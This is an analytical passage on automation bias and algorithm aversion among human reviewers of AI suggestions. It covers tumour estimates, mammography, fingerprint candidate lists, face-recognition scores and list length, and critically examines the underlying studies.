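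These results don't show that a company should hire sceptics, because more than half of the suggestions were wrong, so a general inclination to reject them improved accuracy. Suppose that sceptics' undercorrection is ten percentage points lower than enthusiasts' and their overcorrection ten points higher. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, the sceptics' accuracy would be 1.4 points higher than the enthusiasts'. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, it would be nine points lower. We can't tell from the experiment whether sceptics are better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones or simply reject more of everything.

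### When the answer is an estimate

Anchoring can affect answers much more in pathology than it could in the emissions task. Before a laboratory tests a tumour sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates the *tumour cell percentage*, the share of cells in the sample that are cancerous. If the share is too low, the test can miss a mutation. Counting every cell would take too long, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates differ widely.

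In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 specialists, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate this percentage for 20 images. At least two weeks later, the specialists judged the same images again, this time seeing a working AI system's estimate, the cells it had detected and some example images that explained its output. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

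With the AI, the specialists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they could take their time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image.

Rosbach and colleagues also examined whether specialists correctly judged the share to be above or below 25%, the minimum for one common method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the specialist switched to the AI's side of this threshold. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one. An estimate can get closer to the true share and still end up on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, if the true share is 27%, a specialist who changes her estimate from 45% to 24% after seeing the AI's 20% reduces her error from 18 points to three but wrongly rules the sample out for that method.

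The 38 spoiled answers are about 7% of the 560 assisted estimates, which the paper reports as the rate of automation bias. An older review found rates between 6% and 11% in other medical fields. This way of counting understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the 560 include estimates where the AI was right and others where the specialist was already wrong. However, some of the 38 answers might have changed without the AI, and there is no way to know how many because nobody in the experiment estimated twice unaided.

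To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model that expresses the final estimate as a weighted sum. Leaving aside a constant, it was

Final estimate = 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

A specialist who first said 40% and then saw 60% would settle a little below 50%. The weights changed with the time limit and with the quality of the AI's estimate:

| | Weight of own first estimate | Weight of AI's estimate |
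|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten seconds | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the specialist | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the specialist | 0.64 | 0.30 |

When two people make independent estimates and are about equally good, it is sensible to average them because their errors partly cancel, so a weight of 0.44 is not in itself a sign of bias. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards another person's advice, which is less than they should. The specialists moved nearly half the way towards the AI's answer, which helps explain why their average error fell.

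The last row of the table has the clearest evidence of harm. When the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the specialists' first estimates, they still gave it a weight of 0.30. They gave it far more weight when it was closer, so they seem to have been partly able to tell good estimates from bad ones. But taking a second look could also explain part of this difference. A specialist whose first estimate was poor would probably improve it on a second look even without help, and if the AI was accurate, that would also bring her closer to its estimate. A group that estimated twice without the AI would have shown how much of the movement came from the second look.

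### Time pressure

The ten-second limit increased the error of unaided estimates by 1.7 percentage points and that of assisted estimates by 0.5. The AI reduced error by 3.1 points with the limit and by 1.8 points without it, but this difference was well within chance.

Specialists relied more on the AI under the ten-second limit. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. This is partly reasonable, since people with so little time to look should be less sure of their own estimates.

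Specialists gave up right answers for wrong ones equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times out of 280 in each condition. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. A countdown is also an imperfect imitation of a busy laboratory, where the time pressure comes from the number of samples and pathologists can decide which ones to hurry.

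### Advice from a machine or a person

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether it matters who gives the advice. They compared 236 US Army officer cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or younger who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture of an aircraft and decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. On the easier items, they could see everything they needed to tell whether the advice was right.

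When the AI's advice on an easy item was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The paper's unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are about half as large because they are shares of all easy items with AI advice, including those where the AI was right.

People changed their answers about as often whether the advice came from an AI or a person. Across all items, the public did so in 12.1% of cases with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. For cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Much apparent deference to machines may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

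The cadets took the adviser's testing into account, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when it had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6% when the testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). In this experiment the advice was right equally often under both descriptions. But a real system with a good test record deserves more trust than one without, and the cadets did trust the tested adviser more.

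Kahn and colleagues think that military education and experience with AI probably explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Skill at the task may be another reason. In five practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to follow the advice. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in that the public came from nine countries and took part in 2022, three years before the cadets.

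Unlike in the emissions experiment, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This is another reason to be careful about choosing reviewers by their opinions of AI.

### What experience protects against

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated each of 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested ratings, which were presented as an AI's, were right on the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong on 12 of the other 40.

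In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans from 20 patients. Each reader judged every case with and without an AI system. On some scans, the system had marked a harmless variation in an artery's shape as an aneurysm.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, unaided | Same scans rated unremarkable, with the AI's false mark |
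|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The most experienced radiologists in the mammography study still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. By contrast, the false marks on the brain scans did not change how often very experienced readers rated a scan as unremarkable. This may be because an expert can check a marked spot on an artery and recognise a harmless variation that a beginner has never seen. A BI-RADS category sums up an impression of the whole image, and choosing between neighbouring categories is partly a matter of judgement, so a suggestion can more easily influence the decision.

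That explanation is a guess. The brain scan figures also rest on 30 ratings per group, too few to rule out a moderate effect on the experts. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the fall from about 80% in the mammography study is a comparison with right suggestions, not with unaided reading. Part of the fall therefore comes from losing the help of right suggestions, and it is unknown how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone.

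The more experienced pathology specialists relied less on the AI. On the scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four levels of experience, from under five years to over 15. But this measure combines reliance on good and bad advice. A specialist who relies less on the AI avoids some of its errors but also misses some of its help, so lower reliance alone doesn't mean better judgement.

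Specialists who were more confident in their first estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident in their assisted estimates had relied on it more. Confidence was also higher on average with the AI than without it. A hospital that seeks second opinions only when doctors are unsure could therefore miss some cases in which the AI has made a doctor confident and wrong.

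Warning reviewers also doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from following wrong answers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The review adds that nobody has run a comparable experiment with sonographers, who interpret ultrasound images while still moving the probe. They have less time to reconsider than someone who reads a finished scan, so the X-ray results may not apply to them.

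### Rejecting right suggestions

A reviewer who resists wrong suggestions by resisting all suggestions will lose the benefit of the right ones. When the machine is usually right, this can cause more errors than over-reliance. If a machine is right on 95 items out of 100, a reviewer who rejects 4% of its right answers introduces an average of 3.8 errors. Over-reliance would lead to as many errors only if she missed about three quarters of the machine's five wrong answers.

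*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists this tendency as *algorithmic aversion*, alongside automation bias. The term suggests a dislike of machines, and some people do lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it performs better than people overall. Beck and colleagues trace this finding to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. But a reviewer can also reject a correct suggestion because she is sure of her own answer or because, like the people who checked BlackBerry's emissions, she doesn't know enough to recognise that it is correct. Showing her the machine's excellent record might reduce her dislike of it, but wouldn't teach her the accounting rules she needs to judge its suggestions.

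Rejecting a machine's correct answer can be as harmful as trusting a machine too much. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement.

Kahn and colleagues report almost identical rates of algorithm aversion for the public (45.1%) and the cadets (44.4%), far above the rates at which either group followed wrong advice. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. These rates probably don't support that conclusion. The 45.1% is 718 out of 1,592 easy items with AI advice, but the advice was correct on only about half of those items, so about 90% of the public's answers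 after correct advice would count as aversion. That rate is probably so high because the count includes everyone who kept their first answer, even when it was already correct and agreed with the AI.

On that reading, when the AI's advice was right, both groups switched to it in roughly a tenth of cases. The cadets had been much more accurate during practice, so they probably had fewer wrong answers to correct, and may well have accepted right advice more often when their first answer was wrong. Relative AI reliance would show whether they did, because it leaves out cases in which the first answer was already right.

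The pathology results raise a similar difficulty. Rosbach and colleagues observe that specialists seemed reluctant to accept AI estimates that contradicted their own, whether or not the AI was correct. The specialists benefited from assistance when they corrected 29 mistakes after seeing the AI's estimates, but to judge under-reliance we would also need to know how many mistakes they didn't correct when the AI could have helped.

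### Weighing the gains against the losses

Whether suggestions raise overall accuracy depends on the terms in the formula for the net effect, above all how often the machine is wrong. In most of these experiments, it was wrong far more often than a hospital or company would tolerate. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the mammography study, about half the time in the aircraft task and 57% of the time in the emissions results. If the least experienced radiologists had behaved the same way with a system that was wrong on only 5% of mammograms, their overall accuracy would have been about 77%, compared with 62% at the experiment's error rate.

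The reviewers might have checked a more reliable system less. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2017 review in which Lyell and Coiera reported that people make significantly more automation bias errors with a system that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore understate how often reviewers would miss an error in real use.

The typical harm from a wrong suggestion is probably smaller than the mammography figures suggest. Rosbach and colleagues cite the same review for an estimate that wrong advice from medical decision software raises the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. If that is a relative increase, doctors who would get 20 out of 100 cases wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice. When a system is right most of the time, a small gain in accuracy on the cases it gets right is enough to outweigh that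 harm.

Suggested answers can improve accuracy. In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, correct alerts prevented most of the medical students' prescribing errors, and the pathology specialists' estimates improved even though their AI was poor on about half of the images. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* mentions another pathology system that improved performance overall but misled people on hard cases. An average can hide this pattern, so a laboratory that buys such a system mainly for hard cases may not get the improvement it expects.

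In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did well where people were better than the AI and badly where the AI was better. People's skill at the task probably explains the difference. A reviewer who is good at the task has some basis for telling right suggestions from wrong ones, while one who is much weaker than the AI usually has less and will often be wrong when she overrules it. But in the group's later meta-analysis, people with AI outperformed people alone, so a hospital whose only alternative is unaided doctors can benefit from suggestions even if its doctors do worse with AI than the AI would alone.

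Medical experiments often include far more sick patients than doctors normally see, and radiologists who expect many cancers may read differently whether or not they have an AI. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a design that can separate this effect from the AI's. Radiologists read mammograms from ordinary screening, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. The researchers also had the original assessments from the clinic. A difference between those assessments and the new unaided readings suggests an effect of the high number of cancers or some other feature of the experiment, while a difference between the two sets of new readings suggests an effect of the AI.

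All these comparisons use unaided reviewers as the baseline, but reviewers' unaided skill may change over time. Bengio and colleagues describe a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after their clinics introduced it. They caution that research on such effects is at an early stage. If the decline is real, a hospital that keeps comparing assisted with unaided reading will see the AI's apparent benefit grow, even if assisted reading gets no better.

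## Rank order and confidence scores in a candidate list

A fingerprint or face search usually returns a list of candidates. The most similar is usually at the top, and each candidate often has a score beside it. Reviewers can therefore see which candidate the machine rates highest before comparing any, which may affect how carefully they look at the rest.

### How a search ranks and scores candidates

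Police search for matching fingerprints with an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS), which works from the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, explain that the software maps the relative positions of these points, sometimes after an examiner has added or removed a few by hand. The software then compares this map with those of the stored prints and ranks the prints by similarity. Examiners typically look at the top 10 to 20.

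Face recognition software converts each photographed face into a set of numbers and compares two sets to calculate a similarity score. The chance that two photographs show the same person depends on this score, but also on how many strangers in the database could score as high and how likely the right person is to be in the database. A score of 98 out of 100 therefore does not mean a 98% chance that both photographs show the same person.

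### Why large databases return close non-matches

Suppose that f is the chance that a stranger's face scores above some high threshold, and that the database holds N strangers. A search then finds N × f of them above the threshold on average, and the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million, a database of a million people has a 63% chance of containing at least one such stranger. In a database of ten million, a search will find about ten. Software that always returns a fixed number of candidates will fill the list with the nearest strangers even when the right person is not in the database.

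Fingerprint examiners call a very similar print from the wrong finger a *close non-match*. The best-known error involving one came in 2004, when the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield to a print from the Madrid train bombings. According to Gibb and Riemen, the review of the case attributed the error to an unusual similarity between the prints, along with confirmation bias and other factors.

Close non-matches are hard to reject even for people who know nothing about the machine's ranking. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs that commercial face recognition programs had wrongly scored as the same person. The set also included some true matches, and the volunteers did not see the programs' decisions. They caught fewer of the errors that had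 passed a stricter threshold.

The volunteers also did better with some programs' errors than with others', although the four programs were about equally accurate. Each volunteer judged only 12 pairs, and only three of the errors came from each level of strictness, so the results depend heavily on a few faces. Still, reviewers can evidently make more mistakes on high-scoring candidates even when they don't see the scores.

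### Separating information from bias

If the search is accurate, a candidate's position at the top of the list is itself evidence. In American government tests of fingerprint software, the best program left the right print out of the top five in only 1.94% of searches, according to Biometric Update's *ELFT shows improvements in latent fingerprint biometrics accuracy*. Results in a working laboratory can be far worse. CSAFE (2025), a forensic research centre at Iowa State University, reports that in tests that examiners did not know about, the right print appeared in the top ten only 41.7% of the time.

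In an invented example, each search returns ten candidate prints. The list includes the right print in 40% of searches, and when it does, that print is ranked first 95% of the time. The top candidate is therefore right in 38% of searches, and each of the other nine is right in about 0.2% on average. Given those odds, it is sensible for an examiner to spend longer on the first print.

The same examiner could still judge the prints badly because of their order. She might see agreement that isn't there between the first print and the mark, or dismiss the eighth print after a glance. To detect this, researchers have to show the same print in first place to some examiners and in eighth place to others. Both groups then compare the same print with the same mark, so a difference in their answers must come from the position. Comparing her errors on first and eighth prints would not reveal the effect,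 because the first print is usually more similar to the mark and so easier to mistake for a match.

### Moving the right print down the list

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions*, did this with 23 experienced fingerprint examiners. The examiners received the lists through the software they used for remote work and believed the cases were ordinary. This is a considerable strength, because people who know researchers are watching may check more carefully than usual.

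Dror and Wertheim chose 160 marks of medium or low quality and searched for each in a database of prints from just over 3,000 people. Half of the searches gave a list of 10 candidates and half a list of 20. They then inserted the matching print into some lists at one of four positions and left it out of others. Each examiner had to compare every candidate with the mark and call it an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. That made 2,400 comparisons per examiner and 55,200 in all.

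The matching print was on 1,832 lists, and the examiners failed to identify it on 502 of them, or 27.4%. A little over half of these misses were wrong exclusions. In the rest, the examiner answered "inconclusive", which is a less serious error because it doesn't rule out the right person. The table combines the two.

| Position of the matching print | Missed, list of 10 | Missed, list of 20 | Missed, both lengths |
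|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.8% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| Second (list of 10) or third (list of 20) | 30.9% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 30.3% | 32.2% | 31.3% |
| Last | 23.7% | 28.9% | 26.3% |

Position had no significant effect on misses overall (p = 0.336), and examiners missed the print about as often when it was listed first as when it was listed last. Across the three lower positions, they missed it 28.6% of the time, 2.4 percentage points more than in first position. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from 1.7 points fewer misses to 6.5 points more. The experiment therefore rules out a large average effect but not a moderate one.

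The examiners spent significantly longer looking at the matching print when it was first in the list than when it was anywhere else, even though the times for the last position also included closing and submitting the list.

Dror and Wertheim tested whether the effect of position depended on how long examiners spent on a comparison, and found that it did (p = 0.007). When examiners decided quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower in the list than one at the top. The difference shrank in longer comparisons, and the model's coefficients imply that it reversed in the slowest ones, with slightly more misses at the top. Because these opposite effects largely cancel out, position could matter in quick comparisons without clearly affecting the total number of misses.

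The experiment can't establish that a low rank makes examiners hurry and so miss matches, because the examiners decided for themselves how long to look. A quick decision may be careless, but a distorted mark can also make a true match look so different that the examiner excludes it at once. If low rank caused many misses by shortening comparisons, there should also have been clearly more misses lower down the list. Dror and Wertheim warn that the link between time and errors is a correlation.

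An experiment that imposed a time limit would better test whether rank matters most to examiners in a rush. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* makes this plausible, since it reports that people relied more on automation when they had less time. But that experiment tested reliance on an algorithm's decisions about faces, not on positions in a list.

### Wrong identifications at the top

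The examiners wrongly identified a print 49 times (0.09% of comparisons), and most of these errors involved candidates in the first two positions. At first sight this looks like strong evidence that examiners trust the top of the list too much.

However, Dror and Wertheim moved only the matching print. The other candidates stayed in order of similarity to the mark, so the most confusable prints were still near the top. Even examiners who ignored rank would have made most of their wrong identifications there.

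Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these errors occurred on lists that also contained the right print further down. They argue that similarity alone would have led the examiner to the right print, so the wrong print's position must have caused the error. This doesn't follow, because the examiners judged each print separately and missed more than a quarter of the true matches. An examiner can mistake a similar print for a match whether or not the right one comes later.

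Many of the 49 errors may have been input mistakes rather than errors of judgement. In 37 cases, the examiner had reported more than one identification on the same list, though at most one could be right. Examiners told the researchers that this probably happened when someone clicked twice or pressed the wrong button. Without these cases, 12 wrong identifications remain, or about one for every 300 lists. They still clustered at the top, but the pattern was statistically significant only on lists of 10 (p = 0.007), not on lists of 20 (p = 0.090).

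The possible slips also include the most striking examples. On the lists of 20 that contained the right print, examiners made four wrong identifications, all above the right print. All four were on lists with several identifications, so the examiners may have identified the right print as well rather than overlooked it. Dror and Wertheim are still cautious about discarding the 37 cases, because an examiner who expects to find the match at the top may also click less carefully there.

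A database of 3,000 people contains few close non-matches. The same examiners might have made more wrong identifications with a list from a national database, so neither 0.02% nor 0.09% is a usable estimate of the error rate in real searches.

### Two experiments on fingerprint scores

The report's second experiment used new marks and varied the scores beside the prints. For some lists, the researchers spread the scores further apart so that the top candidate stood out more. They also shuffled the prints on some lists while leaving the scores in descending order, so a print's score and rank could be unrelated to its similarity to the mark.

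Spreading the scores did not significantly change how often examiners missed the matching print (p = 0.186). Shuffling raised the odds of a miss by about 47% (p = 0.004), but it also cut the average score beside the matching print by almost half, from 2,936 to 1,539. Examiners may have missed more matches because the print was lower on the list, because its score was lower, or both. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the report's claim that rank influences examiners more than scores do.

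Wrong identifications again clustered at the top of the list. The most similar print can be anywhere on a shuffled list, so comparing shuffled and unshuffled lists might have shown whether position or similarity was responsible. However, with only 31 wrong identifications, the researchers could not test whether the pattern differed between the two.

The third experiment varied the order, the scores and the position of the matching print together. Examiners missed 15.6% of the matches, and none of the changes had a significant effect by itself. Shuffling, which had mattered in the second experiment, made no detectable difference (p = 0.568). Position had no detectable effect on misses (p = 0.884) or on the time spent on the matching print (p = 0.299).

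A more complicated model did show effects that depended on combinations of score, time and position, but some were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They built this model by removing factors step by step until only the useful ones remained, a method that can easily pick up chance patterns. A new experiment would be needed to confirm these effects.

Later summaries overstate these results. In the abstract of *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, the journal article on the 55,200 comparisons, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) write that position affected false exclusions and false inconclusives, but they don't mention that it had no significant effect on average. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) go further in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They write that the researchers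 randomised the order of the search results and that examiners more often identified whichever print was at the top, whether or not it matched. In the main experiment, however, only the matching print changed places, and the examiners identified it about as often at the bottom as at the top.

### Random scores beside faces

Stewart and Kukucka ran an experiment on confidence scores in which 149 members of the public acted as face examiners. Each participant saw a surveillance image of an armed robber and three candidate faces that a search had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the candidates. None of the three was the robber.

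Participants rated each face's similarity to the robber on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.21 for the face with a score of 98, 3.58 for the one with 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84. The faces were shuffled at random among these scores, so their actual resemblance to the robber can't explain the difference.

The experiment doesn't establish that the scores alone led participants to rate the first face highest. The face with a score of 98 always came first, the one with 90 second and the one with 84 third, so participants may have rated the first face highest because it was first. Showing the scores in random order as well would have separated the two explanations.

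The scores had no visible effect on whom participants accused. Of the 110 people who picked one of the three men, 34.5% chose the man with a score of 98, 31.8% the man with 90 and 33.6% the man with 84, close to the even split expected if scores didn't matter (p = 0.938).

This evidence is weaker than it appears because each participant made only one such choice. With 110 choices, the 95% confidence interval for the top candidate's share runs from about 26% to 43%. An increase from 33% to 40% would matter a great deal to the people in the photographs, but an experiment of this size would probably miss it. The ratings allow a more sensitive test because every participant rated all three faces, which let the researchers compare ratings within each person.

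Everyone also saw the same four faces. If one candidate looked much more like the robber than the others, most people might have chosen him whatever his score, and different faces might have given a different result. Testing each person on dozens of lists, with new faces each time, would show how much scores influence choices and whether some people are more susceptible than others.

Many participants may have hardly looked at the scores. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes when asked afterwards which of six statements about the candidates were true. The scores were also all high and close together, so participants had much less reason to favour the first candidate than a reviewer who sees a 98 followed by a 41.

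In a second task, the same people compared another robber with three candidates who had biographical details instead of scores. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man described as having committed similar crimes, 26.2% chose the one said to have been in prison at the time, and 22.6% chose the one said to have served in the military. The details were randomly assigned to the candidates, so they must have influenced the choice. It is still unclear whether biographical details sway people more than scores, because the first task used white faces and the second used Black ones, and most participants were white.

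### When the right answer is not on the list

None of the candidates was the robber, so everyone who picked a face accused an innocent person. In the task with scores, 74% of participants did so. A list like this makes it easy to choose the most similar candidate when the right answer is "none of these".

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people who make such decisions at work. The Australian passport office searches its database for each applicant's face, to catch people who already hold a passport under another name. The researchers took real application photographs and had the software find the eight most similar faces among more than a million. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They showed the eight faces in random order and gave participants 18 seconds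 to find the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

Twenty-four passport officers whose job included checking such lists were right 48.1% of the time. Forty-eight untrained students and members of the public did about as well, at 47.6%, while seven specialist face examiners reached 69.1%. Length of service made no detectable difference in either professional group.

The specialists were better at rejecting wrong faces, whether or not the applicant was on the list. They wrongly answered that the applicant was absent about as often as the others did, although with only seven specialists a real difference could have gone unnoticed. According to one of the researchers, in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018), the average person chose the wrong face 40% of the time.

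Because the order was random, rank can't have caused these errors. Most of the difficulty probably came from the faces. The photographs of the same person were taken years apart, and the software had selected the strangers from a huge database for their resemblance to the applicant.

The right answer was on half of the lists, far more often than in practice. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. Suppose an officer finds the earlier photograph on 70% of the lists that contain it and picks a stranger on 5% of those that don't. In 10,000 applications, she would flag about 18 of the 25 fraudulent ones and about 499 honest ones. Only 3 or 4 of every 100 people she flagged would have applied under a false name.

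Better face recognition software may not make candidate lists easier to judge. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images?*, describe research by Clothier and colleagues that compared lists from older and newer programs. The strangers on the newer programs' lists looked more like the person being searched for. Examiners using those lists chose the right face less often when it was there and were less likely to reject the whole list when it wasn't.

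A wrong choice can also influence later evidence. Police may put the selected person's photograph in a lineup, where a witness chooses among six faces. Argueta and colleagues had participants learn a face and then look for it in such lineups. In some lineups, the researchers replaced the learned face with the most similar stranger from a collection of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 photographs. The other five faces were always less similar. Participants were more likely to pick a wrong face, and more confident in their wrong choices, when the stranger came from a larger collection.

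The witness's choice then looks like independent confirmation of the search, although both went wrong because the suspect closely resembles the culprit. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police to hold a lineup after a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect.

Examiners sometimes wrongly choose a candidate who isn't at the top of the list. Police in Michigan wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a face search ranked him ninth of 243 candidates.

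### Shuffling the list and hiding the scores

A laboratory could remove the influence of rank by shuffling the candidates before an examiner sees them, but it would lose the time that ranking saves. Suppose a search returns 20 candidates, and examiners always recognise the match and stop when they find it. If the match is ranked first 95% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be in any other position, examiners make an average of 1.5 comparisons with the ranked list and 10.5 with a shuffled one.

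That is a large saving, but only on lists that contain the match. On lists without it, the examiner has to compare all 20 candidates either way.

| Share of lists with a match | Comparisons per ranked list | Comparisons per shuffled list | Saved by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.15 | 19.05 | 5% |
| 50% | 10.75 | 15.25 | 30% |

Dror and Wertheim say that real searches usually don't find a match, so the saving is likely to be nearer the upper row than the lower one. Where the rules require examiners to compare every candidate, as they did in the fingerprint experiments, the order saves no comparisons. It can still save time if examiners look only briefly at the lower candidates, but shuffling would be meant to prevent that.

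Ranking probably saves reviewers more effort by shortening the candidate list than by ordering it. Knorr and Davis, in *Next Generation Identification system*, report that a more accurate matching algorithm has allowed the FBI's fingerprint units to compare fewer candidates per search. A laboratory can keep this benefit without showing the ranking if its software selects, for example, the ten closest prints and displays them in random order.

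Some tasks depend on the order of the candidates. The clinicians who screened publications with LEADS could quickly handle those at the top and bottom of its ranking. Shuffling the list would have removed this advantage.

It is less certain how much shuffling would improve a laboratory's accuracy. The fingerprint experiments found no consistent effect of position on missed matches, and White and colleagues' participants made errors on about half of their lists despite the random order. The fingerprint experiments also did not test shuffling as a remedy, because the examiners still saw scores in descending order and had every reason to think that the top print was the software's best candidate. Examiners who know that the order is random, and see no scores, might treat the candidates more evenly, or they might still favour the first, since people tend to prefer the first option even when they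 know nothing about the rest. Giving a second examiner the same prints in a different order would at least prevent both from favouring the same candidate because of its position.

Hiding the scores doesn't add comparisons, but it withholds information. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on pairs of faces in which people saw the output of a program that was right every time. None of them matched its accuracy, even with its answers on the screen. When a program is that much more accurate than its reviewers, hiding its score removes the best evidence they have.

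Replacing the score with a verdict is a poor compromise. Participants in Mueller and colleagues' study were equally accurate whether they saw the similarity score or only a match or non-match decision. But with the decision alone, they leaned more towards "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Telling reviewers to disregard the machine's output may not work either. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment in which people followed a fictitious algorithm's labels even after the researchers told them to ignore the labels.

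Whether to hide the score should therefore depend on how others will use the reviewer's decision. In a criminal case, a court may hear that the software found a strong match and that an examiner confirmed it. If the examiner relied partly on the software's score, the court counts the same evidence twice. A passport office that only wants to catch as many false applications as possible has less reason to hide the score. It could also have reviewers judge the faces without scores and combine their answers with the scores afterwards. Edakoth and colleagues mention research in which combining independent human and machine decisions this way improved accuracy.

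The Dutch police already remove names and other irrelevant details from their fingerprint candidate lists but still show the scores. Gibb and Riemen write that the force is considering hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, but that this needs more research first. A trial could give examiners lists from the same searches, either ranked with scores or shuffled without scores, and tell them when a list is shuffled. It could record the time spent per list, the matches missed and the wrong identifications. The trial would need a large database, so that the lists contained realistic close non-matches, and a realistic share of lists without the right print.

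## How many candidates to show

A laboratory that shows its examiners ten candidates instead of three is more likely to include the right one. But the examiners then have more wrong candidates to read and to mistake for the right one. The best number of candidates depends on which effect is larger.

### Coverage and choice

A *top-k list* shows the k answers that the machine rates most likely, with the same k for every item. A single suggestion is a top-1 list. *Coverage* is the share of items whose right answer is in the list shown. The earlier formula for assisted accuracy also works for lists if coverage (C) replaces the share of right suggestions, and h1 and h0 are the reviewer's accuracy when the list does and doesn't contain the right answer:

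Assisted accuracy = C × h1 + (1 − C) × h0

A longer list raises C but usually lowers h1. It may also lower h0, because someone who has just read ten plausible answers may be less inclined to look for an eleventh. The figures in this table are invented:

| Candidates shown | C | h1 | h0 | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 97% | 40% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 95% | 92% | 30% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 20% | 83.4% |

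Showing ten candidates instead of three puts the right answer on four more lists out of 100. But on the 95 lists that already had it, reviewers choose correctly eight percentage points less often, which means 7.6 fewer correct choices.

How fast h1 falls depends on how well reviewers recognise the right answer. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extremes. An "expert verifier" always picks the right answer if it is on the list, so their accuracy equals the coverage and a longer list can only help. A "random guesser" picks a listed answer at random and does best with a single candidate. Real reviewers are somewhere in between, and a skilled one can probably use a longer list than a beginner.

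### Conformal prediction step by step

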